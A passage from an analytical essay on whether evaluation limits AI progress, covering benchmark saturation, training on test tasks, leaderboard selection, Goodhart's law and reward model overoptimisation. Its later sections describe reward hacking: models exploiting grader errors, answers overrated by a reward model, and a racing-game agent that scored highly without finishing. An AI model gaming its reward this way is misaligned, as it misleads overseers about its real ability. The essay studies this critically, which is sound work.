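A dataset is also different from an evaluation. Deep Blue's programmers used the grandmaster games to guide its openings, not to judge how well it played. Only the newspaper recordings, ImageNet and the Atari games were also used as shared tests. So even if Wissner-Gross is right about data, his argument only weakly supports the view that evaluation limits progress.

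### Humanity's Last Exam

Wang's claim that people will achieve every evaluation they can state holds up better on recent tests of language models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) contains about 2,500 very difficult questions from experts in many academic subjects, with answers that a grader can check. The best model tested in the paper got 8% right. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools. That took 22 months, less than the gap between two CASP contests.

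The wait was probably so short because laboratories by 2025 already had enormous computing budgets and a general method, pretraining followed by RL, that they could apply to almost any test with checkable answers. Having such a test may therefore be much closer to enough for progress now than it was in protein prediction in 1994. The engineer Tom Adamczewski worked on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. He said on an Epoch AI podcast that models had saturated many of his early tasks before he could release them. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance projects, the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

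The speed is weaker evidence of how fast models are improving in general. The exam excluded questions that leading models could already answer, so the first scores were low by design. The first models tested also had no tools, so some of the later gain may come from letting models look things up or run calculations. Laboratories also train for such tests. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), Lambert calls popular benchmarks "training goals" and says that laboratories commonly buy training data that looks practically identical to the test questions. He notes that scores on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 0–5% to above 20% soon after release.

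The way tests are chosen also makes Wang's claim look stronger than it is. People who build a benchmark usually want it to distinguish the next few generations of models, so they pick tasks that current models fail and better ones might soon pass. They don't track progress on a goal like curing Alzheimer's disease with regular scores, and Wang's definition would exclude it anyway because an evaluation has to be fast. His claim therefore covers only goals on which researchers can check their progress quickly, and we would expect them to reach those first.

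### What researchers say is holding them up

Many researchers think poor evaluation is slowing progress. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and asked whether respondents agreed that "The lack of rigor in evaluating AI systems is impeding AI research progress." Of those who answered, 75% agreed or strongly agreed, 8% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 17% did neither.

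The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. AAAI does not say how many answered this question. Respondents could skip topics, and people who worry about evaluation may have been more likely to answer questions on it. The statement is also much weaker than the claim that evaluation is scarce. A professor could agree that careless evaluation impedes research and still think that a lack of chips impedes it far more. Someone who complains of a lack of rigour may want researchers to run existing tests more carefully rather than invent new ones.

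When researchers were asked about the biggest challenge in evaluating AI systems, 40% chose a lack of suitable methods, 26% the difficulty of seeing inside the systems, and 18% the cost and time. Nine in ten said they spent more than 10% of their working time on evaluation, and three in ten said they spent more than 30%.

### The cost of evaluation in money and time

Evaluation is also expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard publicly compares AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), its organisers spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks, or 21,730 attempts in all. They ran each combination only once, which is not enough for a reliable result. On tau-bench, the customer service test that Yao recommends, an agent's score can drop from 60% on a single attempt to 25%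 if it has to succeed eight times in a row. Running every combination eight times would cost about $320,000.

Researchers have found ways to run simpler tests with less computing. Many questions in a typical question-and-answer benchmark barely distinguish one model from another, so a small selection produces nearly the same ranking with a hundredth of the computing or less. For tests of agents, the best reported reduction that preserves the ranking is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. In some areas of science, evaluation takes far more computing than training. The Well, a collection of 16 physics and biology datasets, requires researchers to train a new design 80 times, for 12 hours each time, before they can report full results.

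Such bills can keep universities and independent testers out. Hugging Face calls evaluation a rounding error for a company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model. This may be slightly too dismissive, because laboratories test many versions that they never release. The leaderboard cost an average of about $4,400 per model. A company that tested 300 internal versions this way, eight times each, would pay over $10 million at public prices. A leading laboratory could afford that, although it is a lot to spend on testing.

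Evaluation can also take a long time, which is harder to fix with money. In July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported a warning from OpenAI researcher Noam Brown at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Brown said that models would soon be able to work on a task for weeks or indefinitely, so evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it. This could slow down development. A company with enough chips can run 500 test tasks at once, but if each task takes the model two weeks, the company still has to wait two weeks for the results. If researchers needed those results before choosing their next experiment, ten rounds of evaluation would take 20 weeks.

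Laboratories could shorten the wait by scoring a model's progress partway through or by using shorter tasks. But the shorter test would be a proxy for the longer one, and researchers would have to check from time to time that the results still match. Brown was describing a possible future rather than a measured delay, but if he is right, evaluation could hold up progress even on tasks that everybody knows how to grade.

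Building new tests takes time as well. On the Epoch AI podcast, the host said that most benchmarks saturate within months, that very good ones last a year or two, and that some now cost millions of dollars to make. Adamczewski thought that two more engineers would have sped up MirrorCode a lot, and guessed that AI tools had roughly doubled his own speed. His colleague Greg Burnham was less hopeful about using AI to expand a collection of unsolved mathematics problems. The hard part is thinking of an interesting unsolved problem whose solution a program can check, and Burnham did not find AI systems very good at that.

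### Computing power and data as rival limits

Many people in AI think other shortages matter more. Lambert argues that progress depends heavily on finding and preparing the right data, and that recent gains have tracked computing power closely. OpenAI's spending gives him some support. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the company had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of released models. A company would be unlikely to run so many experiments if it had no useful way to score them. But it might still be scoring them on the wrong things, so the spending is better evidence that computing power is scarce than that evaluations are good.

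Ross Taylor, who worked on language models at Meta before founding a startup, says in Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI* (2025) that there is an "evals crisis". He says there are too few good evaluations of real-life work and of automated research, and that this impedes anyone building agents. But he also says that when one company's model is worse than another's, the usual reason is that the company failed to get enough resources to its talented people. These claims are compatible, because companies may all lack a good test for office work, for example, while computing power and organisation determine which of them does best on the tests they share.

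It is also hard to distinguish a shortage of data from a shortage of evaluations. Microsoft's engineers, for example, had plenty of code but could turn very little of it into working RL environments, which count as both data and evaluations.

In the natural sciences, Taylor expects the main limit to be the instruments that produce the data. He says there would have been no Kepler without the telescope. Kepler derived his laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's naked-eye observations, but Taylor's point holds because Brahe's instruments were the most accurate of their day. A biologist often has to run a physical experiment to test an AI system's idea, and a simulation will help only if it is accurate enough. More computing power would give her more ideas to test, but she would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

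## Whether researchers optimise whatever metric they are given

Few people dispute the premise that researchers optimise clear metrics, perhaps because it can mean several different things. A machine translation researcher, for example, can use a program to score each translation by comparing it with a human one.

- She may work on translation, rather than on humour, because translation has an agreed score.
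- She may try several methods and keep whichever scores highest.
- She may tune her system to the quirks of the test, such as the newspaper style of its human translations.
- She may never ask whether a higher score means a better translation.

Choosing problems and methods by score is often good practice if the score is a good one. Tuning to a metric's quirks makes the score a worse guide, and a researcher who never asks what the score means won't notice. Wang's remark that researchers "just wanna optimize" could cover all of these behaviours, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

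### Choosing problems that have a score

Nobody records the projects researchers turn down, so the evidence here is indirect. Some of it comes from the datasets they use. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how evenly researchers spread their work over the datasets available for each of 133 tasks, such as recognising faces. The data covered 2015 to 2020 and came from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers and their results.

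They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. A task with five datasets used 58, 20, 11, 6 and 5 times would have a coefficient of 0.60, the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 in five years, though by less in language research.

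Researchers also often borrowed datasets built for other tasks. About 58% of papers did so in the median task, and 72% in computer vision. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images used a dataset made for that purpose. Most tasks had more purpose-built datasets than borrowed ones, but researchers used the purpose-built ones less. Twelve institutions introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 uses recorded across the whole catalogue.

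So most researchers get their tests from somebody else, often from the same few places. There can be good reasons for this. If ten groups test their face recognition systems on ten different collections of photographs, nobody can tell which system is best. Large collections are also expensive, and some need material that few institutions have, such as medical records. The study is weaker evidence about whether researchers avoid problems that lack a score, because everyone in the catalogue was already working with a dataset.

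*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined what researchers say in favour of their own work in 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. It identified 59 qualities that researchers presented as good. The most common were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work, and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed how it might do harm.

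Most of these authors seem not to have felt they had to explain why their problem was worth solving. That fits the idea that an established task with an established score needs no further defence. But people write papers partly to satisfy reviewers, so the reasons they give may not be the reasons they started the work. Someone who has found a faster way to train any neural network may also have no particular social need in mind. And even these very successful papers did not rely on accuracy scores alone, since they also claimed novelty and efficiency.

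Some researchers have also moved towards problems with no agreed metric. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, note that leading laboratories now have teams for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and for alignment, the attempt to make models act as people intend. Conferences give prizes for such work, although researchers have no settled definition of either goal. Lotfi and colleagues worry that people in these fields are already optimising convenient proxies, such as how often a model refuses a request. If so, researchers sometimes take up a problem that has no clear metric, but they tend to look for one soon afterwards.

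### Choosing methods by score

There is much better evidence that researchers choose methods by score. Moritz Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this the "iron rule" of machine learning. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best previous result on a relevant benchmark. Koch and Peterson interviewed researchers, officials and executives for their history of the field, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024). They conclude that a record score gradually became necessary, but never sufficient, for acceptance at the major publication venues.

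This rule has led researchers to accept some good methods despite strong prejudices against them. In 1987 DARPA held the first contest of its speech programme, between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical one from the company BBN Technologies. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams joined. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' views, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a similar stigma around deep learning, and thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without striking results on ImageNet.

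Koch and Peterson argue that this later had a downside, an "epistemic monoculture" in which nearly everyone works on one approach. They estimated how many papers researchers published on different methods between 1993 and 2018. The number on deep learning began to rise sharply in 2013, while the number on rivals such as decision trees and support vector machines stayed roughly level, even though the field was growing rapidly.

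They attribute this partly to benchmarks. If success means a record score, the safest plan is to start from the method that holds the record and change it slightly. They also give other causes. Larger networks and datasets kept raising scores, and the big technology companies could afford both and had little reason to look elsewhere. Researchers may also have moved to deep learning because it was better, in which case the move looks more like good judgment than herding.

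Which method looks better depends on what researchers measure, though. Machine learning papers used to include a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose one method reaches 80% accuracy with 1,000 examples and 85% with a million, while another reaches 50% and 90%. A hospital with 1,000 scans would have good reason to choose the first method after seeing their learning curves. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these graphs, and such a table would show only that the second method is five points more accurate.

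The winner can also depend on which tasks go into the benchmark. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the results of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, which averages scores on eight language tasks. Across the 70 possible combinations of four tasks, six different models came first, and the top five changed almost every time.

The choice of tasks in a benchmark can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 90 on reading comprehension, 70 on logical inference and 60 on working out what pronouns refer to, while model B scores 80, 78 and 74. A benchmark that averages the reading and inference scores puts A ahead, by 80 to 79. One that averages the inference and pronoun scores puts B ahead, by 76 to 65. A researcher who follows the score will build on A in the first case and on B in the second.

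Hardt notes that when a benchmark combines rankings instead of scores, adding a weak model can change the order at the top, as a minor candidate can change the result of an election. Suppose A beats B on two tasks and loses to B on a third, and the benchmark adds up their places. A has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A leads. Then two weak models enter, which come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, where A drops to fourth. A now has 6 and B still has 5, so B leads.

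So which method scores best depends partly on which tests the field happens to have adopted. Dehghani and colleagues found a different problem in fields without standard benchmarks, such as recommender systems, which suggest films or products to customers. Researchers there had more freedom to choose their own tasks and testing procedures, so they could pick ones that suited their method instead of optimising a metric they were given. This can make published comparisons even less reliable than those based on a single, imperfect test that everyone has to use.

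### Practising for the test

Tuning to a particular test is harder to detect, because a tuned model and a better one both get higher scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt found a way to tell the two apart. They were looking for training on the kind of task in the test, not for contamination, and developers may do such training quite openly. For example, a developer who expects people to judge a model by MMLU might add many other multiple-choice questions to its training.

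They compared more than 50 openly available models from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and about 17 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. They then gave every model the same extra training on relevant questions and tested them again. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead practically disappeared.

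Hardt compares this to an exam in which one student has crammed and the other hasn't, so their marks don't show who is the better student. One remedy is to let both cram from the same book before the exam. With models this takes fairly little compute, because the researcher only has to add a short round of training at the end.

The result is good evidence that developers were preparing their models for popular tests, whether or not they thought of it that way. The newer models may still have been better for users, since someone who wants help with arithmetic would prefer a model already trained on it. The comparison also held training computation equal, so it leaves out any advantage newer models gained from using more. It covers only two tests, and only models from 2024 or earlier, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning.

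*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, describes another way to tune to a test, by choosing among many versions of a model. It concerns Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the result they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

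This can raise a score through luck alone, as picking the best of 100 equally good versions does on a coding test. Fresh votes after the release would gradually remove that advantage, but not the advantage of a version that voters actually prefer. They may prefer it because it is chattier or more flattering, which doesn't necessarily make a model useful.

Something like this happened with Llama 4. Meta announced that an experimental version it had optimised for conversation had come second in the Arena. The version it released to the public ranked about 30 places lower. Singh and colleagues also trained a small model on different mixtures of data. It won about 24% of comparisons on a test built from Arena-like questions when the mixture contained no Arena conversations, and about 50% when it contained a large share of them. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but the experiment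 shows how much a company can gain from having a leaderboard's data to train on.

### Rebuilding the old tests

If researchers mainly tuned their systems to tests, their progress should disappear on a new test of the same kind. Image recognition is a good place to check because researchers there competed on the same few sets of pictures for years. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test in 2019, models scored lower on the new pictures but ranked in roughly the same order. Recht's team also rebuilt the test for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Hardt notes that more than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, so researchers had many chances to exploit its peculiarities.

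Accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 pictures fell by 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model, but the models' ranking again hardly changed. A one-point lead on the old test corresponded to a lead of about 1.7 points on the new one, whereas overfitting would have made the leads shrink.

Recht and colleagues also checked whether how they chose pictures could explain the lower scores on ImageNet. They made another version of the new test, using the pictures that human labellers had agreed on most readily, and the drop in scores disappeared.

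Researchers later tested the methods themselves by building ImageNot, a dataset of noisy pictures from the web that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as they could make it. They then trained the best-known network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. According to Hardt, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. The field had spent most of a decade choosing designs by their ImageNet scores, and those choices were also good for quite different pictures.

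Years of competition did little damage to ImageNet as a test, whereas language models show clear signs of having been trained for theirs. The most likely reason is that the rules were different. Teams in the ImageNet contest had the same training pictures, so they competed mainly through the design of their networks. The developer of a language model can choose almost any training data, including thousands of questions just like those in the test, and often doesn't disclose what it chose. How much researchers tune to a test therefore seems to depend on how much the rules allow.

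These experiments compare one way of recognising pictures with another, so they can't show whether better picture recognition led to better robots or to improvements in anything else that wasn't tested. They also support trusting a test's rankings much more than its scores. Someone who chose the top model on the old CIFAR-10 test would probably have chosen well, but might have found it less accurate than its score suggested.

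### Asking what a score means

Some evidence suggests that researchers report scores out of habit. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) covers 3,867 papers from the same catalogue that Koch and colleagues used. For 77% of the 2,298 benchmark datasets in the sample, papers reported only one kind of metric. The most common was accuracy, the share of answers that are right.

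Accuracy can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. If 50 of 1,000 scans show a tumour, a program that calls every scan healthy is 95% accurate but doesn't find a single tumour. Recall, the share of tumours found, would expose the problem because it would be 0%. Papers reported no other kind of metric for 83% of the datasets on which they reported accuracy.

Accuracy works well when the possible answers are about equally common, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. The way papers report metrics is more worrying. Blagec and colleagues found 63 variations on the name of the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of positive predictions that are correct. In some cases they could not work out from a paper which metric it used. All of this evidence is from 2020 or earlier, and practice may have improved.

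With language models, the more common problem is that people read too much into a score. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) traces how descriptions of benchmarks have changed. MNIST and ImageNet were introduced as datasets or databases for testing a program's accuracy. MMLU had the more ambitious aim of measuring the knowledge a model had acquired during pretraining. In 2024 the paper introducing MMLU-Pro, a harder version, described MMLU and two other benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence". According to Sühr and colleagues, the creators of those three benchmarks had never claimed this.

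The contents of MMLU show why the claim needs some defence. The test has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much as chemistry in a simple average over all questions. This is probably because law questions were easier to find, rather than because a theory of intelligence supports that weighting.

But many researchers do ask what scores mean. Sühr and colleagues work in machine learning, as does Hardt, who has spent years studying why benchmarks work as well as they do. One group made Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, because they thought MNIST had become too easy and was overused. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) complain that developers can choose to report only their best results and that test questions leak into training data. They propose PeerBench, a system run more like a school exam, with secret questions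 and supervised testing. They are promoting their own platform, but they probably wouldn't have built it if they trusted the existing tests.

Others think a better test would not address the main problem. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) argues that reviewers should value a paper for its idea and for experiments designed to examine it, and care less about small leaderboard gains. In the 2023 collection, Kyunghyun Cho argues that researchers could do much better at evaluation if they didn't "lazily maximize the number of publications".

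These critics may not be typical. Lotfi and colleagues cite a study of 60 benchmarks for language models to argue that, when models saturate one benchmark, the field usually creates another without asking whether this is a good way to judge progress. Some researchers have made a career of asking what a score means, but in an ordinary paper on a familiar benchmark, plausibly neither the authors nor the reviewers ask.

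### Research without a score to win

Some important ideas in AI came from people who had no benchmark to beat. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. The 2014 paper that introduced the idea stated that it made no claim to produce better pictures than existing methods. One reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough for the conference, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

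Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust each weight in a neural network, has an even less direct history. Seppo Linnainmaa set out its mathematical core in 1970 in a Finnish-language master's thesis on numerical errors in computer calculations, which did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied related techniques to neural networks in 1974 while trying to model political forecasting. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular in 1986. Nobody could have set a benchmark for it beforehand, because nobody knew the field needed it.

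A third case shows that researchers can neglect a useful method when it scores poorly. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a network design that can retain information over a long sequence, such as a sentence. Many researchers were then turning to support vector machines, which did better on the benchmarks of the time, and the LSTM attracted little attention for about a decade. It later powered voice assistants used by millions of people.

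Lotfi and colleagues use these cases to argue that a field too focused on benchmarks will lose such ideas before anyone finds a use for them. They acknowledge a weakness in this argument, since all their examples eventually succeeded and we can't count the ideas that researchers abandoned for good. They reply that conservationists can't say which extinct species would have proved essential either, and that this uncertainty is a reason to preserve a variety of species.

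That reply is fair, but the cases are also evidence against the claim that researchers simply optimise the metrics they are given. Hochreiter, Schmidhuber and other early neural network researchers kept working on neural networks for years while other methods scored better. A few such people can matter a great deal, because everyone else can adopt their method once it starts to get the best results. That is roughly what happened in 2012, when researchers who had hardly used neural networks switched to them after seeing one set of results.

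### What a higher score brings

Researchers have good practical reasons to care about scores. A doctoral student with one year for a project could modify the leading method and hope to gain half a point on a well-known benchmark, or she could try a new method that might one day be much better. Hundreds of people have spent years tuning the leading method, and there are plenty of tools for it. Even if her new method is the better idea, its results will probably be worse at the end of the year.

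Neural networks for translation had this problem for a long time. Researchers had built early versions by 1997, but statistical translation remained dominant for well over a decade, until computing power, data and training methods had improved enough for neural systems to compete. A student who had chosen neural translation in 1997 would have been right, but she might have had to apply for several jobs before anyone recognised it. Hiring committees can compare publications and record scores much more easily than they can judge whether an unusual idea will succeed in 15 years. Systematic evidence on hiring is scarce, but Koch and Peterson also describe small improvements to the leading method as the safest career choice.

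Companies want good scores for their launch announcements, and Hardt notes that chief executives now cite their MMLU results to shareholders. A bad showing can be expensive. *Benchmarking Culture* (Recht, 2026) links the failure of Llama 4 to Meta's decision to rebuild its AI division, which cost $14 billion for new talent alone. Recht argues that once people declare their expectations and a metric, "everything becomes optimization". He rather admires machine learning for being honest about its competitiveness.

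But second place in the Arena didn't help Meta much, because people who used the released version of Llama 4 thought it was bad. Recht expects buyers' spending to decide the future of these products, whatever their leaderboard rankings. That gives a company selling a model a reason to look beyond its scores. The doctoral student has no such reason, because nobody has to pay to use her method.

The word "simply" is therefore too strong. Researchers argue about metrics, replace them, sometimes choose them to suit a method, and occasionally ignore them for years. Most still choose between methods by score, and they will train their systems for a particular test if the rules allow it and the reward is large enough. Doubting a metric doesn't always stop them from optimising it. A student may know that a benchmark is poor and still spend three months on it because she expects reviewers to ask for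 her score.

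## How far a rising score can depart from real ability

A student who spends three months raising a score she doesn't trust may still end up with a better model. This depends on how closely the score tracks what she cares about, and on whether it continues to do so as she optimises it.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Governments hoped to control inflation by limiting the amount of money in the economy, because the two had moved together in the past. But a central bank can restrict only the kinds of money it counts, and financial firms can invent others. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that such a pattern can be real and still depend on the institutions that existed when people collected the data.

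The better-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit this wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern a year later. This version claims more than Goodhart did, since it covers every measure and leaves out his "tend to".

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a measure can fail when people optimise it. In regressional Goodhart, the score equals the goal plus noise, so anyone who picks the highest score also picks a lot of noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. A team makes the same mistake when it tests 100 equally good models and reports the best score, which is high only by luck. Manheim and Garrabrant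 consider this effect unavoidable, because no measure is exact.

In extremal Goodhart, the score follows the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, illustrate this with the length of a chatbot's answers. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a grader trained on that data will learn to reward length. A model trained against this grader will then write longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen at OpenAI.

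Causal Goodhart can occur even when scores aren't extreme. If a score rewards length, but longer answers are better only because they tend to contain more information, even a little padding will raise the score without improving the answer.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different aims. Chatbot Arena's operators want to learn which model people prefer, but a company wants first place and can test dozens of private versions to get it. The same problem arises when machine learning systems score people. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) discusses programs that decide who gets credit. These programs give borrowers a reason to change whatever the decision is based on.

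### Choosing the best of 100 models

All four variants describe how a measure can get worse, but not how much is lost by optimising it. Suppose a laboratory wants the most useful of 100 candidate models. It can't observe usefulness directly, so it picks the model with the highest test score. Assume that scores and usefulness are both normally distributed, with a correlation of *r*. The test ranks the models perfectly when *r* is 1 and is no better than picking at random when *r* is 0.

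The highest of 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If *r* is the correlation between score and usefulness, a model that scores *s* standard deviations above average is, on average, *r* × *s* standard deviations above average in usefulness. The top-scoring model's expected usefulness is therefore about 2.5*r* standard deviations above average, which is 2.0 when *r* is 0.8 and 0.75 when *r* is 0.3.

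Suppose the candidates complete 60% of their users' tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A model chosen with a perfect test would complete about 70%. One chosen with the test that has a correlation of 0.8 would complete about 68%, and one chosen with the test that has a correlation of 0.3 would complete 63%. Even though only 9% of the variation in scores reflects usefulness at a correlation of 0.3, choosing by score is still better than choosing at random, which would give 60% on average.

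The same arithmetic gives a rough answer to whether a laboratory should improve its tests or train more models. With 10,000 candidates instead of 100, the top score would be about 3.85 standard deviations above average. At a correlation of 0.3, the winner's expected usefulness would rise from 0.75 to 1.16. Keeping 100 candidates and raising the correlation to 0.5 would be better, giving 1.25. But if the correlation were already 0.8, the extra candidates would raise expected usefulness to 3.1, while a perfect test would raise it only to 2.5. So improving evaluations helps most when they are poor. However, a laboratory rarely knows the correlation for its own tests, because calculating it requires measuring usefulness directly.

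Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that in cases like this, the correlation between score and goal shrinks towards zero as we look only at higher and higher scores, but the goal itself keeps improving. They call this "benign" Goodhart. If the overall correlation is 0.8, it is only about 0.4 among the top 1% of scorers. The test becomes a poor guide to which of the best models is better, as Strathern's wording implies, but it was still worth optimising.

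### When more optimisation makes things worse

Gao and colleagues tried to find when optimising a proxy stops helping. They studied reward models, which are graders like the one Microsoft trained to predict raters' preferences. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion weights as the "gold standard" instead of people. They had it compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to imitate its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of these smaller models and measured how the gold-standard score changed.

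At first both scores rose. After a while the small model's score kept climbing, but the gold-standard score levelled off and then fell. When the team optimised by generating *n* answers and keeping the best, the gain in the gold-standard score closely followed the formula

gain = *d*(α − β*d*).

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would usually write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the proxy's faults reduce that rate. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at *d* = α/β.

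With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain would peak at *d* = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. It would disappear at *d* = 4, or the best of about 24 million, so picking among a model's ordinary answers would do net harm only beyond that number. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, because each step of training starts from where the last one ended. With reinforcement learning, the gold-standard score followed a slightly different curve, *d*(α − β log *d*), but it also rose and then fell.

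Larger reward models, and ones trained on more comparisons, allowed more improvement before the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues argue that noise alone can't explain the decline, because it would only make the gains smaller than expected. They mainly blame extremal Goodhart, since the optimised answers were unlike anything the small reward model had learned from. They calculated that collecting fresh comparisons as the model changes should reduce the damage, though not the part caused by noise.

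These experiments used GPT-3-generation models. Developers now also rely heavily on verifiable tasks, whose graders fail in other ways. The gold standard was itself a model, so the curves leave out any harm from human raters preferring the wrong answer.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) later proved, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that whether a proxy goes badly wrong depends on how often it makes enormous errors. Statisticians call the distribution of the proxy's errors heavy-tailed if extreme values are fairly common, and light-tailed if they are very rare, as in the normal distribution.

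Suppose that answers differ in quality by about a point, and that a grader scores them correctly except for a bug that adds a random bonus of up to 1,000 points to about one answer in a thousand. A team that keeps the highest-scoring of ten answers will almost never encounter the bug and will usually get a good answer. If the team instead chooses from 10,000 answers, about ten will have a bonus, and the one with the biggest bonus will score highest. On average, that answer will be no better than one picked at random.

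Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that reinforcement learning can also raise a model's score without improving its real ability, even with the usual penalty for straying from the original model. If large errors in the reward are common enough, a model can get an enormous average reward by producing a few vastly overrated answers and leaving the rest unchanged. But optimising the reward keeps improving the real result if the errors are light-tailed (large ones are very rare) and unrelated to quality.

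Kwa and colleagues then tested two reward models on tens of thousands of pieces of text. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. That is mildly reassuring, but they doubt that the errors are unrelated to quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied a case in which the score most overrates the worst answers. In that case, optimising the score makes the true result as bad as it can be.

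A model can also learn to find such errors. Kwa and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which a program trained on a racing video game got a high score without finishing the course. The 100 candidate models couldn't exploit the test's errors in this way, because nobody had trained them to. A model trained against a grader for long enough may find any error that raises its score, however rare that error was at first.

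### Neglecting what the score leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate score can mislead people if it covers only part of a job. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied employees who divide their effort between several tasks. They wanted to explain, among other things, why firms often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their employees respond strongly to bonuses.

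In a simplified version of their model, an engineer works 40 hours a week on a coding assistant. She spends *x* hours improving its benchmark score and the rest improving how well it handles customers' untidy files, which nobody measures. Without a bonus, she spends 20 hours on each because she cares about both. The company then offers her *b* dollars for each hour's worth of progress on the benchmark. If departing from an even split bothers her as much as losing 10(*x* − 20)² dollars, she will choose the *x* that maximises *bx* − 10(*x* − 20)², which is *x* = 20 + *b*/20.

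Customers need the assistant to do both tasks well, so we can model its value to them as the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other.

| Bonus per hour | Hours on the benchmark | Hours on untidy files | Value to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| $100 | 25 | 15 | 375 |
| $200 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| $400 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

As a company raises an engineer's bonus for progress on a benchmark, that progress doubles and the product becomes worthless, even though the benchmark contains no noise and the engineer never cheats. The company would do best to pay her a fixed salary.

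A result this stark depends on assuming that a bonus won't persuade her to work longer hours and that none of her benchmark work helps with untidy files. Either assumption might be wrong, but a team with a limited training budget faces a similar choice, as Microsoft's engineers did when they gave coding ten times the weight of multilingual text.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

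Software offers some of the best evidence on how far scores differ from useful work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 repairs, much like the calendar task, taken from 12 open-source Python projects. On the benchmark, a model's patch (its change to the code) only has to pass the hidden tests. In a real project, one of the maintainers responsible for the code also has to accept it.

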